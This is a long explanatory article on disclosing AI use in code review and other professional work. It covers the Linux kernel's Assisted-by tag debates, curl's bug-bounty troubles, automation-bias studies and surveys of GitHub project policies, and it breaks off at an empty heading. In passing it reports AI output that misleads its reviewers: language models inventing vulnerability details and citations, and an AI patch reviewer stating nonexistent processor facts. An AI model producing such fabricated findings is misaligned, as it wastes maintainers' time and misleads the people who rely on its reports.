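# Disclosing AI use in professional work, and whether disclosure changes how reviewers check it

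## What a disclosure can and cannot tell a reviewer

A disclosure of AI use is an author's statement that an AI system helped make a piece of work. Software projects, courts, journals and some clients now ask for one, mostly because of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. These can produce a legal brief or a working program in minutes, but their output can be wrong even when it sounds confident. The usual argument for asking is that the reviewer, the person who has to check the work, will check it better knowing where it came from.

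Review means different things in different trades. In software, an author submits a pull request, a proposed change that shows each line it would add or remove. A maintainer reads it, perhaps runs it, asks questions, and then merges it into the project or rejects it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) describe this as judgment under incomplete information and limited time, not mechanical inspection, and add that reviewers rely on what they know of the author, such as past contributions and familiarity with that part of the code. Journal referees are usually unpaid specialists who read a manuscript and advise an editor whether to publish it; they seldom repeat the work. A judge reads a brief whose citations the other side's lawyers have good reason to check, though they may not. A client checks a consulting report against the contract and whatever its own staff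 happen to know. A doctor who signs a drafted reply to a patient is its reviewer and becomes responsible for it.

The difficulty of checking also varies a good deal. A clerk can find out in minutes whether a court case exists. A maintainer may need a day to find a fault that only appears when two parts of a program run at once, and a referee may have no way to discover that a number in a table is wrong. In all these jobs, though, the reviewer sees only the finished product, and a disclosure adds one fact about how it was made.

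### The forms it takes

The least specific form of disclosure is a general statement that AI was used, such as a sentence in a paper's acknowledgements, a ticked box on a pull request, or a line in a report's appendix. It covers the whole work, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the AI corrected the punctuation or wrote the argument.

A commit trailer is narrower. Programmers record a project's history as commits, each a single change with a description, and a trailer is a structured line at the end of that description, such as "Co-authored-by" or the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by". A label on particular lines is narrower still. The eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) marked generated code with a comment header that gave the name of a fictional AI tool, the time of generation and the prompt. This kind of mark, which shows the reviewer whether a human or an AI produced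 the work, is called a provenance label.

Some judges require lawyers to sign a certificate stating whether AI helped and, often, that a person has checked the result. A false certificate can bring penalties. By contrast, some coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely by themselves, add a co-author line to every commit they make unless the user turns the feature off. A reviewer can see from the line which tool ran, but no person has made a statement about the work. A missing line doesn't show that AI wasn't used, because somebody may have changed the setting or pasted the code in from a chat window.

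There is no obviously right amount of code for a label to cover. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a book-length review of how to run such systems, points out that one pull request may hold human scaffolding, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs, which a single label on the request lumps together. Marks on every line are precise but noisy. Commit trailers are durable, but ordinary operations such as a squash merge, which combines several commits into one, can detach them from the code they describe. Jarmak advises picking the smallest unit whose label survives the project's normal workflow, and testing that it does.

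The kinds of AI use that a disclosure would label are also hard to separate. People commonly distinguish AI-assisted work, which a human made with some help, from agent-authored work, which an AI agent produced and submitted largely by itself. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of reviewers, notes that prompting, generation and manual editing can be so intertwined that a reviewer can hardly tell them apart.

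### The purposes behind it

The reason people most often give for disclosing AI use is that it improves checking, and Jarmak makes a sensible case for this. Machine-generated code has no consistent look, so reviewers who have to guess will scrutinize the obvious examples more closely and let the plausible ones through as ordinary work. Guessing also takes attention away from the code itself. A label removes the need to guess but, as Jarmak also insists, it doesn't verify the code, so its value depends entirely on what the reviewer does next.

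The other purposes of disclosure have little to do with helping a reviewer spot problems. One is legal responsibility, which requires a named person to answer for the work whatever tool produced it. Jarmak distinguishes this from provenance with an example from software maintenance. When a maintainer adopts a contributor's abandoned change, the contributor's name stays on the commits, but the maintainer becomes answerable for submitting them. Another purpose is copyright. American law protects only human authorship, so the US Copyright Office asks applicants to identify any AI-generated parts that are more than trivial. A third is honesty, on the view that a judge or a paying client ought to know how the work was made even if knowing changes nothing they do. The last is record keeping, so that when a fault surfaces a year later, an investigator can investigate whether it arose in generation,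 human editing or merging.

These purposes are best served by different forms of disclosure. A trailer is an excellent record, but reviewers can easily overlook it. A certificate establishes who is responsible without showing which paragraph deserves suspicion. An automatic co-author line adds to the record but does almost nothing for honesty, since no person chose to disclose. So a disclosure rule can be worth having even if it doesn't improve checking, the reason most people give for having one.

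### Four things that might change

A reviewer who learns that AI helped might put in more effort, such as reading for longer, running the tests or looking up the citations. They might become stricter and demand more before accepting the work. They might become more accurate, meaning better at telling faulty work from sound work. Or their opinion of the author might rise or fall. Any of these effects can happen without the others, though it is easy to group them together as "scrutiny".

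Effort is the aspect of review that practitioners talk about. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) builds a causal theory from what practitioners have written. It describes sceptical reviewers who pay closer attention to AI code and take longer to review it. It also describes the opposite effect, in which reviewers pay less attention because AI code tends to look polished, and the change passes review faster. These are practitioners' opinions about reviewing, not measurements of review time.

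Reviewers say they would be stricter with AI-authored code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. If doubts remained, 19.4% said they would block approval of a human-authored request, and 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored one. But nobody in the survey reviewed a change whose faults the researchers already knew, so the answers cannot show whether the extra blocked requests would be mostly bad or mostly good.

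The experiment *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) had reviewers rate the coder's competence separately from the code's effectiveness, because reviewers' opinion of the author needs to be measured on its own.

### Stricter is not more accurate

In an invented example, a maintainer receives 100 changes, 20 faulty and 80 good. Without any label, the maintainer catches 12 of the faulty changes and wrongly rejects 8 of the good ones. If all the changes carried an AI label, the maintainer might respond in one of two ways.

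| | Faulty changes caught (of 20) | Good changes rejected (of 80) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 12 | 8 | 84 | 1.5 |
| Label, stricter reviewer | 15 | 16 | 79 | 1.5 |
| Label, more discriminating reviewer | 16 | 8 | 88 | 2.1 |

The label worked better for the more discriminating reviewer than for the stricter one, even though they caught similar numbers of faults (16 and 15). With the label, the stricter reviewer caught three more faults by rejecting more of everything, including eight more good changes. The more discriminating reviewer caught four more faults without rejecting any more good changes.

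The last column comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well a person can tell two things apart from how ready the person is to say "yes". Imagine that every change gives the reviewer some impression of how faulty it is. Faulty changes give stronger impressions on average, but the two spreads overlap. The reviewer sets a threshold somewhere and rejects whatever lies above it. The quantity d′ ("d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two spreads, in standard deviations:

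$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects, the false alarm rate is the share of good changes that the reviewer rejects, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Without the label, d′ is z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53. For the stricter reviewer it is z(0.75) − z(0.20) = 0.67 + 0.84, or about 1.52. Nothing has happened except that the threshold moved. For the more discriminating reviewer it is z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and here the spreads themselves have moved apart. (The formula assumes bell-shaped spreads of equal width, which real reviewers will only roughly obey.)

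Stricter review can still be worthwhile. Catching three more faults justifies rejecting eight more good changes if letting a fault through is at least 2.7 times as bad as rejecting a good change, which is probably true for software that moves money. But a maintainer can get the same result without any disclosure, by deciding to be stricter.

In this example, the label alone can't help the reviewer tell faulty changes from good ones, because all 100 changes carry it. (If only some changes had labels, and those were faulty more often, being stricter with them would make sense and would help a little.) To improve the reviewer's judgment, the label has to prompt a check that turns out differently for faulty and good work, such as running the edge cases, or looking up every case cited in a brief because language models are known for inventing them.

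The difference between catching 12 and 16 of 20 faulty items could easily be luck. An experimenter needs many more than 20 faulty items, mixed with good ones, before claiming that a label changed accuracy.

### Automation bias

People over-trusted machines long before language models existed, and research on the problem gives some reason to doubt that a warning is enough. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied much of the vocabulary, using "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underuse. Misuse can lead to failures of monitoring, while frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) addressed both misuse and disuse for the US Army.

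In a single decision, the corresponding errors are over-compliance (accepting a wrong suggestion) and under-compliance (rejecting a correct one). If the changes in the example above are an AI's suggestions, the stricter reviewer went from 8 over-compliant decisions to 5, and from 8 under-compliant decisions to 16.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and to miss its errors or the evidence against it. Mosier and colleagues formally define it as the use of automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software. The bias includes omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's incorrect instruction.

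Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes experiments that come surprisingly close to the disclosure question. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, tracking a target with a joystick while watching a map and some gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told this half that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. Over 100 events the aid missed 6 and gave wrong instructions on another 6. The students with the aid overlooked 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events on average, against 0.18 for those without it, and they followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. They did not overrate the aid, either: they guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. (The aid did help overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7.)

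In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions for half of the participants. This made no difference to either kind of error, and it is about the closest the older literature comes to testing a label at the point of decision. Telling students during training that they must verify didn't help, nor did adding a second crew member. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of 6 under the ordinary training to 2.59, but did not change omission errors.

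It is unclear how far this applies to reviewing a pull request or a brief. The students had seconds to respond while handling a joystick, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency appears under those conditions, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A maintainer with forty open requests may be in a similar position, unlike a referee with a free weekend. Unlike a cockpit aid, a language model also writes well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the worry that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

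Disclosure may also lead reviewers to trust the work less, or more if they think well of the tool. Reviewers who do not know that a machine wrote something cannot defer to it for that reason. They can only be fooled by it as they would be by a plausible colleague.

### What a missing label means

All of this concerns work that carries a label, and most work doesn't. Suppose that 80% of the work arriving at some project involved AI, that authors disclose it on 5% of all the work, and that nobody discloses falsely. Then 95% of the work has no label, and 75% of the total is AI work without a label. The share of unlabelled work that used AI is

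$$\frac{0.80 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} = \frac{0.75}{0.95} \approx 79\%$$

Before looking for a label, the reviewer should have put the chance that AI was involved at 80%. Finding no label should lower that only to 79%, a change too small to matter in practice.

Even when many people disclose their AI use, much of the unlabelled work can still be AI work. In an invented example where half of those who used AI disclosed it, two thirds of the unlabelled work would still be AI work. To get that share down to 10%, about 97 of every 100 people who used AI would have to disclose it. Real counts are hard to interpret because they miss undisclosed use. Jarmak's own project found trailers on 14.5% of what it measured, but Jarmak treats that figure as a minimum and refuses to estimate the total from it.

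The people who disclose are also not a random sample. They may be careful people who read the project's rules and tested what the tool gave them, or beginners who never found the setting that turns off the co-author line. On these figures, comparing fault rates in labelled and unlabelled work means comparing an unusual 5% with a group in which nearly four in five also used AI, rather than comparing AI work with human work. A reviewer who checks work less carefully because it has no label is usually checking AI work.

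## The Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag and curl's rule for security reports

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system behind most web servers and every Android phone. Curl is a much smaller program that transfers data over networks and is included in a great many other products. Both projects accept work from strangers, and in 2025 their maintainers began deciding how contributors should declare AI help. The kernel developers mainly wanted a record of AI use, while the curl team wanted to stop false reports of security holes.

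### Signing off a kernel patch

A kernel developer sends a proposed change, or patch, to a public mailing list. The maintainer of that part of the kernel reviews the patch and, if it is accepted, passes it upward towards Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still makes the final decision. Every patch must carry a line beginning "Signed-off-by" with a person's name and email address. By adding this line, the person agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under the project's open source licence.

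The project adopted the certificate in 2004, after the company SCO sued IBM over Unix code it said IBM had put into Linux. Each maintainer who passes a patch along signs it too, which leaves a chain of people who have vouched for it. For instance, Brauner (2026) signed off the patch *coding-assistants*, which changes the kernel's AI rules. Three reviewers are listed below his name, followed by the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation.

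An AI agent may not add this line, because only a person can make a legal statement and answer for it. A person who submits generated code must review all of it, check that its licence is compatible, and sign. The sign-off identifies who vouched for the code, but it doesn't establish where the model got it, and the signer may not know whether it reproduces someone else's copyrighted work. In August 2025 LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, reported that the copyright status of generated code worried many developers, and that a claim against it could land the project in another dispute like SCO's.

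### From the first proposals to Linux 7.0

Sasha Levin, a kernel maintainer who works at Nvidia, first tried to disclose AI use with "Co-developed-by", a tag that kernel developers use for a human co-author. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev thought "Assisted-by" would suit a tool better.

Levin was also involved in the episode that best supports the case for labels. SoylentNews, citing Tom's Hardware, reports that he submitted a patch to kernel 6.15 without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the description. Other developers reviewed and tested the patch, but it was merged with a performance regression, meaning it made something slower. Torvalds admitted that nobody had reviewed it properly, partly because it had no AI label.

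Reviewers missed a fault in a piece of AI work, and the head of the project partly blamed the missing label. But this is one case, judged in hindsight. Levin is a senior maintainer, and reviewers may have been less careful because of his reputation. People also write patches that slow the kernel down. A label might have led reviewers to spend another hour on the patch, but it is hard to know whether they would have found a slowdown that testing had missed.

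By November 2025 Levin was drafting instructions for AI tools, under which agents "MUST" add the tag with the model's version. He wrote in the draft's thread that the version would help developers keep track of the tools in use and improve their workflows. The draft listed "Assisted-by: AI" as a bad example because it was too vague. Kees Cook asked that the tag be left out until developers had discussed it in person.

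They did so at the 2025 Maintainers Summit in Tokyo, an annual meeting of about thirty invited developers. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not commit to enforcing it. Torvalds doubted that the project needed a special tag and thought a sentence in the patch's description would be enough.

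Levin's patch to the kernel's README file turned the agreement into instructions. Corbet suggested a separate document, so that text for machines would not take over a file meant for people, and said he would apply it if nobody screamed. Nobody did, and the result shipped with Linux 7.0 in 2026. Levin's example of the tag was:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The first part names the AI tool and the second gives the model version. Coccinelle and sparse are older, non-AI analysis programs that developers use to rewrite code in bulk or check it for mistakes. Contributors were to list specialised tools like these, but not ordinary ones like editors and compilers.

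In the document, Levin gave only one reason for the tag, that attribution "helps track the evolving role of AI in the development process". He did not mention helping reviewers, and he wrote only that contributions "should" include the tag. Many contributors never saw the document, so in the spring Corbet added a paragraph to the main guide for submitting patches, hoping a few more people would notice. In a copy of the paragraph available on syzbot, an automated testing service for the kernel, he warns that leaving the tag out "may impede the acceptance of your work".

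### The dispute of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 Christian Brauner, another maintainer, asked why the kernel needed a record of which model a contributor had used. In his request for comments, he complained that the project's permanent history had become free advertising for AI companies and their proprietary products. He proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", which would still give a "careful review" signal to anyone who wanted to pay special attention to generated code. He preferred to end disclosure altogether, because most people outside the core group ignored the rule.

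Corbet replied the same day with the reasons he remembered. If a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or a model proved prone to one kind of security flaw, developers could find the commits that might be affected. He would not predict whether the tags would ever be useful for either purpose. Both purposes require nearly complete tagging, since a search finds only the commits that contributors labelled honestly. Theodore Ts'o, in a message that Carvalho Chehab quotes, objected that some developers work with unreleased models whose names are not public.

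The next day Jeff Layton of Red Hat went further and proposed removing the requirement. He argued that people did not follow it consistently, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had made clear what the data was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel versions, disagreed. In the exchange that Layton quotes, he answered that the project should get people to follow the rule, that he did not care if contributors made up a model name, and that he wanted the signal because it affected how he reviewed a patch. Elsewhere in the thread he said the tag was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel.

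This is the closest anyone in the dispute comes to claiming that disclosure changes review, and it comes from somebody who reviews a very large number of patches. But he is describing his own habits, and he gives no indication whether he caught more bad patches or only treated the tagged ones with more suspicion.

Several developers thought the tag recorded the wrong fact. One of them, whom Brauner quotes, offered a scale of sample tags, from a model that translated the commit message to a model that did everything for an author with no idea what the patch does. Ryabitsev's more practical version listed the jobs the model had done, such as design, code generation and tests. This would probably have helped reviewers more than a model's name. A reviewer who knows that a model wrote the tests along with the code has reason to trust passing tests less, and can write a new test.

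Christoph Hellwig pointed to a form of attribution that already worked, in which developers who change code with a tool like coccinelle put the script in the commit message. Anyone can read the script and run it again to get the same change, whereas a language model may produce a different change when given the same prompt again.

Nobody had a good way to enforce the rule. One participant said contributors can deny having used a model even when a patch shows every sign of it, and a maintainer cannot prove otherwise. The same person thought this had already happened in the kernel's memory-management subsystem. Brauner suggested dropping the kernel-wide rule and letting each subsystem make its own.

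Corbet applied Brauner's shorter tag to a branch on 22 July, but he was nervous about it because he did not think it was his job to set policy. He also said at least one maintainer was removing the tags from patches before applying them. Reviewers on the mailing list could still see those disclosures, but they were missing from the permanent history, and keeping them there was the tag's stated purpose. By early September, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* had the shorter form. Levin's draft of November 2025 had ruled out almost exactly that form as too vague.

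### Dropping the tag

The developers agreed to drop the tag at the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), which relies largely on LWN's report of the meeting, says that 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 development cycle up to the seventh release candidate, or about 10%, carried the tag. Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now used language models.

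Airlie was guessing about people, and heavy AI users may send more or fewer patches than others. But if 90% of patches also involved AI, then about 89% of the untagged ones did too, and a maintainer could learn almost nothing from a missing tag.

Thomas Gleixner half-joked that the kernel should have a "Not-assisted-by" tag instead, and Arnd Bergmann said one would be useful for deciding whom to spend time helping. When nearly everybody uses AI, a label on the few who don't would be far more informative. But it would be just as easy to fake, and people would have a reason to fake it if it got them extra help from Bergmann.

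Some contributors had never read the rule, while others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many were ashamed to admit using AI tools, and he worried that a mandatory tag would scare people away from the tools. He had never expected the tag to stop bad patches. In January he had argued that documentation would not fix AI slop (low-quality generated work) because the people who send it do not label it. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the rule or drop it. Shuah Khan still found the tag useful. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended it in July, now supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

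Laurent Pinchart was the main opponent. He wanted the tag replaced with another required form of disclosure, and feared that without one, submitters would push back whenever a maintainer asked about AI. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear, which has value even if some people cheat, as some always have. Torvalds replied that by the same logic the kernel should forbid compilers, on the grounds that anyone who can't write the kernel in assembler doesn't understand what the machine is doing. He expected people to understand their code, whatever tools they used.

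The two were partly arguing about different things, since Pinchart was defending disclosure and Torvalds was attacking bans. The comparison with compilers is also weaker than it looks, because kernel reviewers have to read a language model's output but hardly ever read a compiler's. When code is compiled, they review the source code that goes into the compiler.

Even with the tag dropped, maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. Attendees at the meeting suggested putting this in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. Torvalds did something similar that week with a series of his own. His description gave reviewers much more information than "Assisted-by: LLM" would have, explaining that an AI coding assistant had produced the code, the test programs, the review and the first draft of the text under his direction.

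The cover letter goes to reviewers but usually stays out of the project's permanent history. So the kernel developers gave up the record, which was Levin's stated reason for the tag, but kept the disclosure to reviewers, which might help them check the work. In *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, LPAR argues that without the record, nobody will easily find out whether generated code was to blame if the kernel gets worse. This is a fair complaint, although a record of 10% of the changes would not have settled the matter either.

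LPAR also argues that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable, because American copyright covers only human work and nobody will be able to tell which parts people wrote. This seems overstated, since decades of kernel code were written before language models existed, and the tag never marked which lines of a patch were generated.

In mid-October the Linux kernel project had not yet merged the patch that removed the tag, but by early November its documentation no longer had the section on attribution. AI agents still may not sign off, and the human submitter still bears full responsibility. The document also links to a separate guide on generated content. One developer pointed out on the mailing list that under this guide contributors should disclose their use of code-generating tools. They are therefore still supposed to disclose it, but no longer in a fixed form that a program could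 count.

### False reports at curl

Daniel Stenberg leads curl. From 2019, the project paid people who reported real vulnerabilities through the website HackerOne. In his January 2024 blog post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, Stenberg described a report that had arrived on 28 December 2023.

The reporter claimed to have found a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that lets two programs exchange messages over one open connection. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data to a block of memory than it can hold, and attackers can sometimes exploit one to take over a machine. The report was detailed and in good English, it included a proposed fix, and the reporter had a decent record on HackerOne. Stenberg thought it looked better than the average first report.

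Stenberg sent a standard acknowledgement and read the code three times. Nineteen minutes later he had found nothing wrong, so he asked exactly where the overflow would happen. The reporter's answers contained more made-up details. After several more exchanges, Stenberg closed the report that afternoon because there was no overflow. The replies looked as if a language model had written them, but he never found out for certain.

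Refuting a false report like this is often harder than confirming a true one. A developer can confirm an overflow with one input that triggers it, but to rule one out, they have to trace the length of the data back along every route to that line of code, and even if they find nothing, they may wonder whether they missed a route. A well-written report makes this worse because it gives the developer more reason to keep looking.

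In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg estimated that a report typically occupied three or four members of curl's seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. The team received about two reports a week, and only about 5% of those received that year had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. At that rate, the team handled 19 other reports for every real one, which took more than 28 hours even at the low end of the estimate.

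In May 2025, curl began requiring anyone who reported a vulnerability through HackerOne to state whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the report. Those who said yes could expect follow-up questions to test whether they understood what they had reported, and Stenberg announced that the team would immediately ban anyone who sent in AI slop. He said the project had not yet received a single valid report made with AI help. In its guide for contributors, the project also told people to verify whatever an AI had found and explain it in their own words.

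Stenberg's figures suggest that the rule could achieve little. He judged about 20% of the reports in 2025 to be AI slop. Another 5% were genuine, and the remaining three quarters or so were neither. Even if everyone who sent slop had ticked the box, most of the useless reports would have arrived without a tick, unless many of those also involved AI, which Stenberg could not have known. And someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer without reading it, hoping for a reward, has little reason to admit it.

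Stenberg then announced in January 2026 that curl's bug bounty would end at the close of the month, after it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that proved real had fallen from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. He wanted to remove the incentive to submit badly researched reports, whether or not AI had produced them. Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) attributes the closure to "AI code slop", but the team's main problem was the number of false claims about code that was mostly fine.

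By then Stenberg had also seen AI find real problems. In autumn 2025 Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent the project a long list of possible faults he had found with AI-assisted analysis tools. The curl developers made dozens of fixes from it, mostly for ordinary bugs, and Stenberg publicly praised the tools. In spring 2026 he said the project was now getting less slop and a great many reports, many of them really good, which were taking up hours of his day.

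### Disclosure or evidence

Curl's developers handled each report according to the quality of its evidence. Rogers disclosed his tools, and the developers fixed the problems they could confirm. The WebSocket reporter disclosed nothing, and Stenberg closed the report because the overflow did not exist. If that reporter had admitted using a chatbot, Stenberg might have asked for a working demonstration before reading the code three times, saving him work. But a project can ask every reporter for a demonstration, so that it does not have to rely on them to be honest about using AI.

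The kernel developers now take roughly this approach to bugs that an AI assistant finds. Under the current rules, the assistant must try to build a reproducer, which is a small program or set of steps that makes the bug happen. Maintainers may ignore a report that lacks one. The assistant must also write a fix, check that it works, and state plainly whatever it could not build or test, because maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". It may not send anything itself, and a person must look at the result first. The September version of these rules required both these steps and the tag, so the steps were not introduced to replace the tag, but only the steps remain in the current version.

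A reproducer separates true reports from false ones in a way that a label can't, because a reviewer can check within minutes whether it triggers the bug. Labels have the same limit when the AI is the reviewer. Tabba (2026) explains in *Citation Needed* that Sashiko, an AI program that reviews patches on many of the kernel's mailing lists, finds real bugs but also invents some. It sometimes describes as fact a detail of the processor's architecture that does not exist. Disclosure is complete, since everyone knows that Sashiko is an AI, but a maintainer still has to spend time disproving the claim. Tabba argues that such a false finding does more harm than a missed bug.

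The balance between AI-written bug reports and AI-written fixes may be shifting. In November 2026, Torvalds passed on a note from the maintainer of BPF, which runs small programs safely inside the kernel. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (2026) reports that BPF was now getting AI-written fixes at a higher rate than AI-written bug reports. Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point.

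Demonstrations don't reveal every kind of fault. Levin's patch to kernel 6.15 worked and passed its tests, but it caused a slowdown that nobody had thought to measure. For changes like that, a maintainer still depends on reading the code and on the author having understood it. At the Prague meeting, Torvalds blamed the growing number of patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools. He advised maintainers to give those patches low priority and said it was time to make contributing harder for newcomers. Linux 7.3 alone had nearly 800 of them.

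## What GitHub records show about disclosed AI work

The kernel and curl have unusually outspoken maintainers, and their experience may not be typical. A large share of open source projects store their code and review changes to it on GitHub, a website that hosts millions of projects. GitHub keeps a public record of every pull request, including who opened it, what they wrote in the description, who commented and how long the project took to merge it. Researchers have used these records to count how many projects ask for disclosure, how often contributors give it, and how much review AI work gets. They broadly agree about disclosure rules but disagree about review, where two studies of the same data set point in opposite directions.

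### What projects ask for

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched for rules about AI in the 2,000 active GitHub repositories with the most stars from users. A repository holds one project's code and history. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations, such as the Apache Software Foundation, and classified the resulting 281 policies. Of these, 137 (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, 131 (46.6%) do not mention disclosure, and 13 (4.6%) state that it is unnecessary.

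About half of the projects with a policy ask for disclosure, but most projects have no policy. The researchers found policies in 245 of the 2,000 popular repositories, or 12%. Even if all 137 disclosure rules came from those repositories, they would cover fewer than 7% of the 2,000. The true share may be somewhat higher, because maintainers put rules in unexpected places. In their study of 67 highly visible projects, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gathered material from contribution guides, security files, templates, instruction files for AI agents, announcements and discussion threads.

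Nearly all of these rules are recent. Hora and colleagues also tracked 92 files containing only an AI policy. Maintainers created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised about half. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, an earlier study by Hora and Robbes (2026), found that 51% of 118 policies from 1,000 repositories required disclosure. The share hardly changed as the sample grew.

Some of the policies that Hora and Robbes give as examples of required disclosure are worded more like requests. The maintainers of Electron, a toolkit for building desktop programs, only "encourage" disclosure, and those of Envoy, a program that routes network traffic, say "please". Hora and Robbes's examples of projects that do not require disclosure include one that only tells contributors they need not work out what proportion of the lines came from AI. These cases don't change the overall picture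 much, but the 48.8% probably includes a fair number of requests.

Maintainers who give a reason for wanting disclosure often say that it helps with review. The maintainers of ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, want it so that they can "perform appropriate reviews". Electron's maintainers give the same reason and add that they do not use disclosure to police anyone's tools. Other developers consider the information worthless. The developers of the database ClickHouse compare AI to a keyboard, and those of Goose, which is itself an AI agent, think it would be odd if a contributor had not used AI. If nearly everybody working on Goose does use it, they are right that a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a disclosure.

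The rules differ a good deal in what contributors have to declare. Hora and colleagues counted 122 separate requirements about content:

| What contributors must state | Requirements |
|---|---|
| A description of how they used AI | 56 |
| The name of the tool | 40 |
| The extent of AI use | 16 |
| The model version | 9 |
| Which code AI generated | 1 |

Reviewers would probably benefit most from knowing how much AI was used and which code to look at, but few projects ask for either. Picoclaw, an AI assistant whose developers built much of it with AI, has contributors choose between fully generated, mostly generated and mostly human-written. Kornia, a computer vision library, has a similar scale, and its maintainers promise not to punish anyone who chooses the wrong category when the boundary is unclear. The policy of Godot, a program for making games, handles unclear cases by presuming that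 a change of fewer than 15 lines is trivial, although a change that small can still do a lot of damage.

Most projects want AI use disclosed where the reviewer will see it. Of the 105 places the policies named for disclosure, 68 were the pull request's description and 28 were the commit message. The kernel developers instead started with a permanent record and only later fell back on telling reviewers.

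### Bans and rules against attribution

Hora and colleagues found that 42 of the 281 policies (14.9%) ban AI-generated code, and 15 (5.3%) ban AI from every kind of contribution. The programming language Zig and the video downloader yt-dlp have some of the strictest policies. On projects with these bans, disclosing AI use means admitting to breaking the rules, so the public record will show almost no AI use whether contributors follow the ban or ignore it.

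Developers at Debian, the volunteer project behind one of the main versions of Linux, rejected a ban and left disclosure voluntary, according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*. Debian still expects anyone planning to submit changes in bulk to discuss it first and have a person answer for what the automation does. At Deno, a system for running JavaScript, the maintainers promise no penalty for using AI but will reject a pull request if they suspect that the author hid it. That gives contributors a reason to disclose, but maintainers still have to guess whether someone hid AI use, and disclosure was supposed to remove that guesswork.

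Some maintainers forbid contributors from crediting a language model as a co-author. Contributors to Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, may use a language model, but they must remove any such credit and take responsibility for all of the code. The rule removes a trace of AI use from the commit that a reviewer or researcher might have used. RustPython's maintainers also ban the "Co-authored-by" line for AI, but they require an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model, so the AI use is still disclosed.

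In the instructions that projects write for AI agents, rules like the one at Requests are more common than rules that require crediting the AI, at least for commit messages. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examines two files that coding agents look for, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, in 22,854 popular, active repositories. About a quarter of the repositories had at least one of them. Among the files with rules about commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. But among those with rules about pull request descriptions, 5.7% require disclosure and 1.9% prohibit it.

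The prohibitions and the requirements mostly come from different repositories, so they seem to reflect disagreement between projects, although a maintainer could sensibly want to keep the credit out of the permanent history and still have the author tell the reviewer. The shares are also small, since roughly nine in ten of the files with commit rules do not address the question. The exact percentages deserve some caution because a language model classified the statements, and Zarzycki checked only a small sample by hand and often disagreed with the models about topics.

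An agent that follows a rule against attribution leaves no trailer, so anyone who measures AI use by counting trailers will count its work as human. Zarzycki points out that two projects that use AI equally can leave quite different records, and so can two tools. Of the repositories that had instruction files and at least one marked commit in their latest 100, 88% had a mark from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That share may reflect Claude's default settings more than how many programmers use it.

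### What contributors declare

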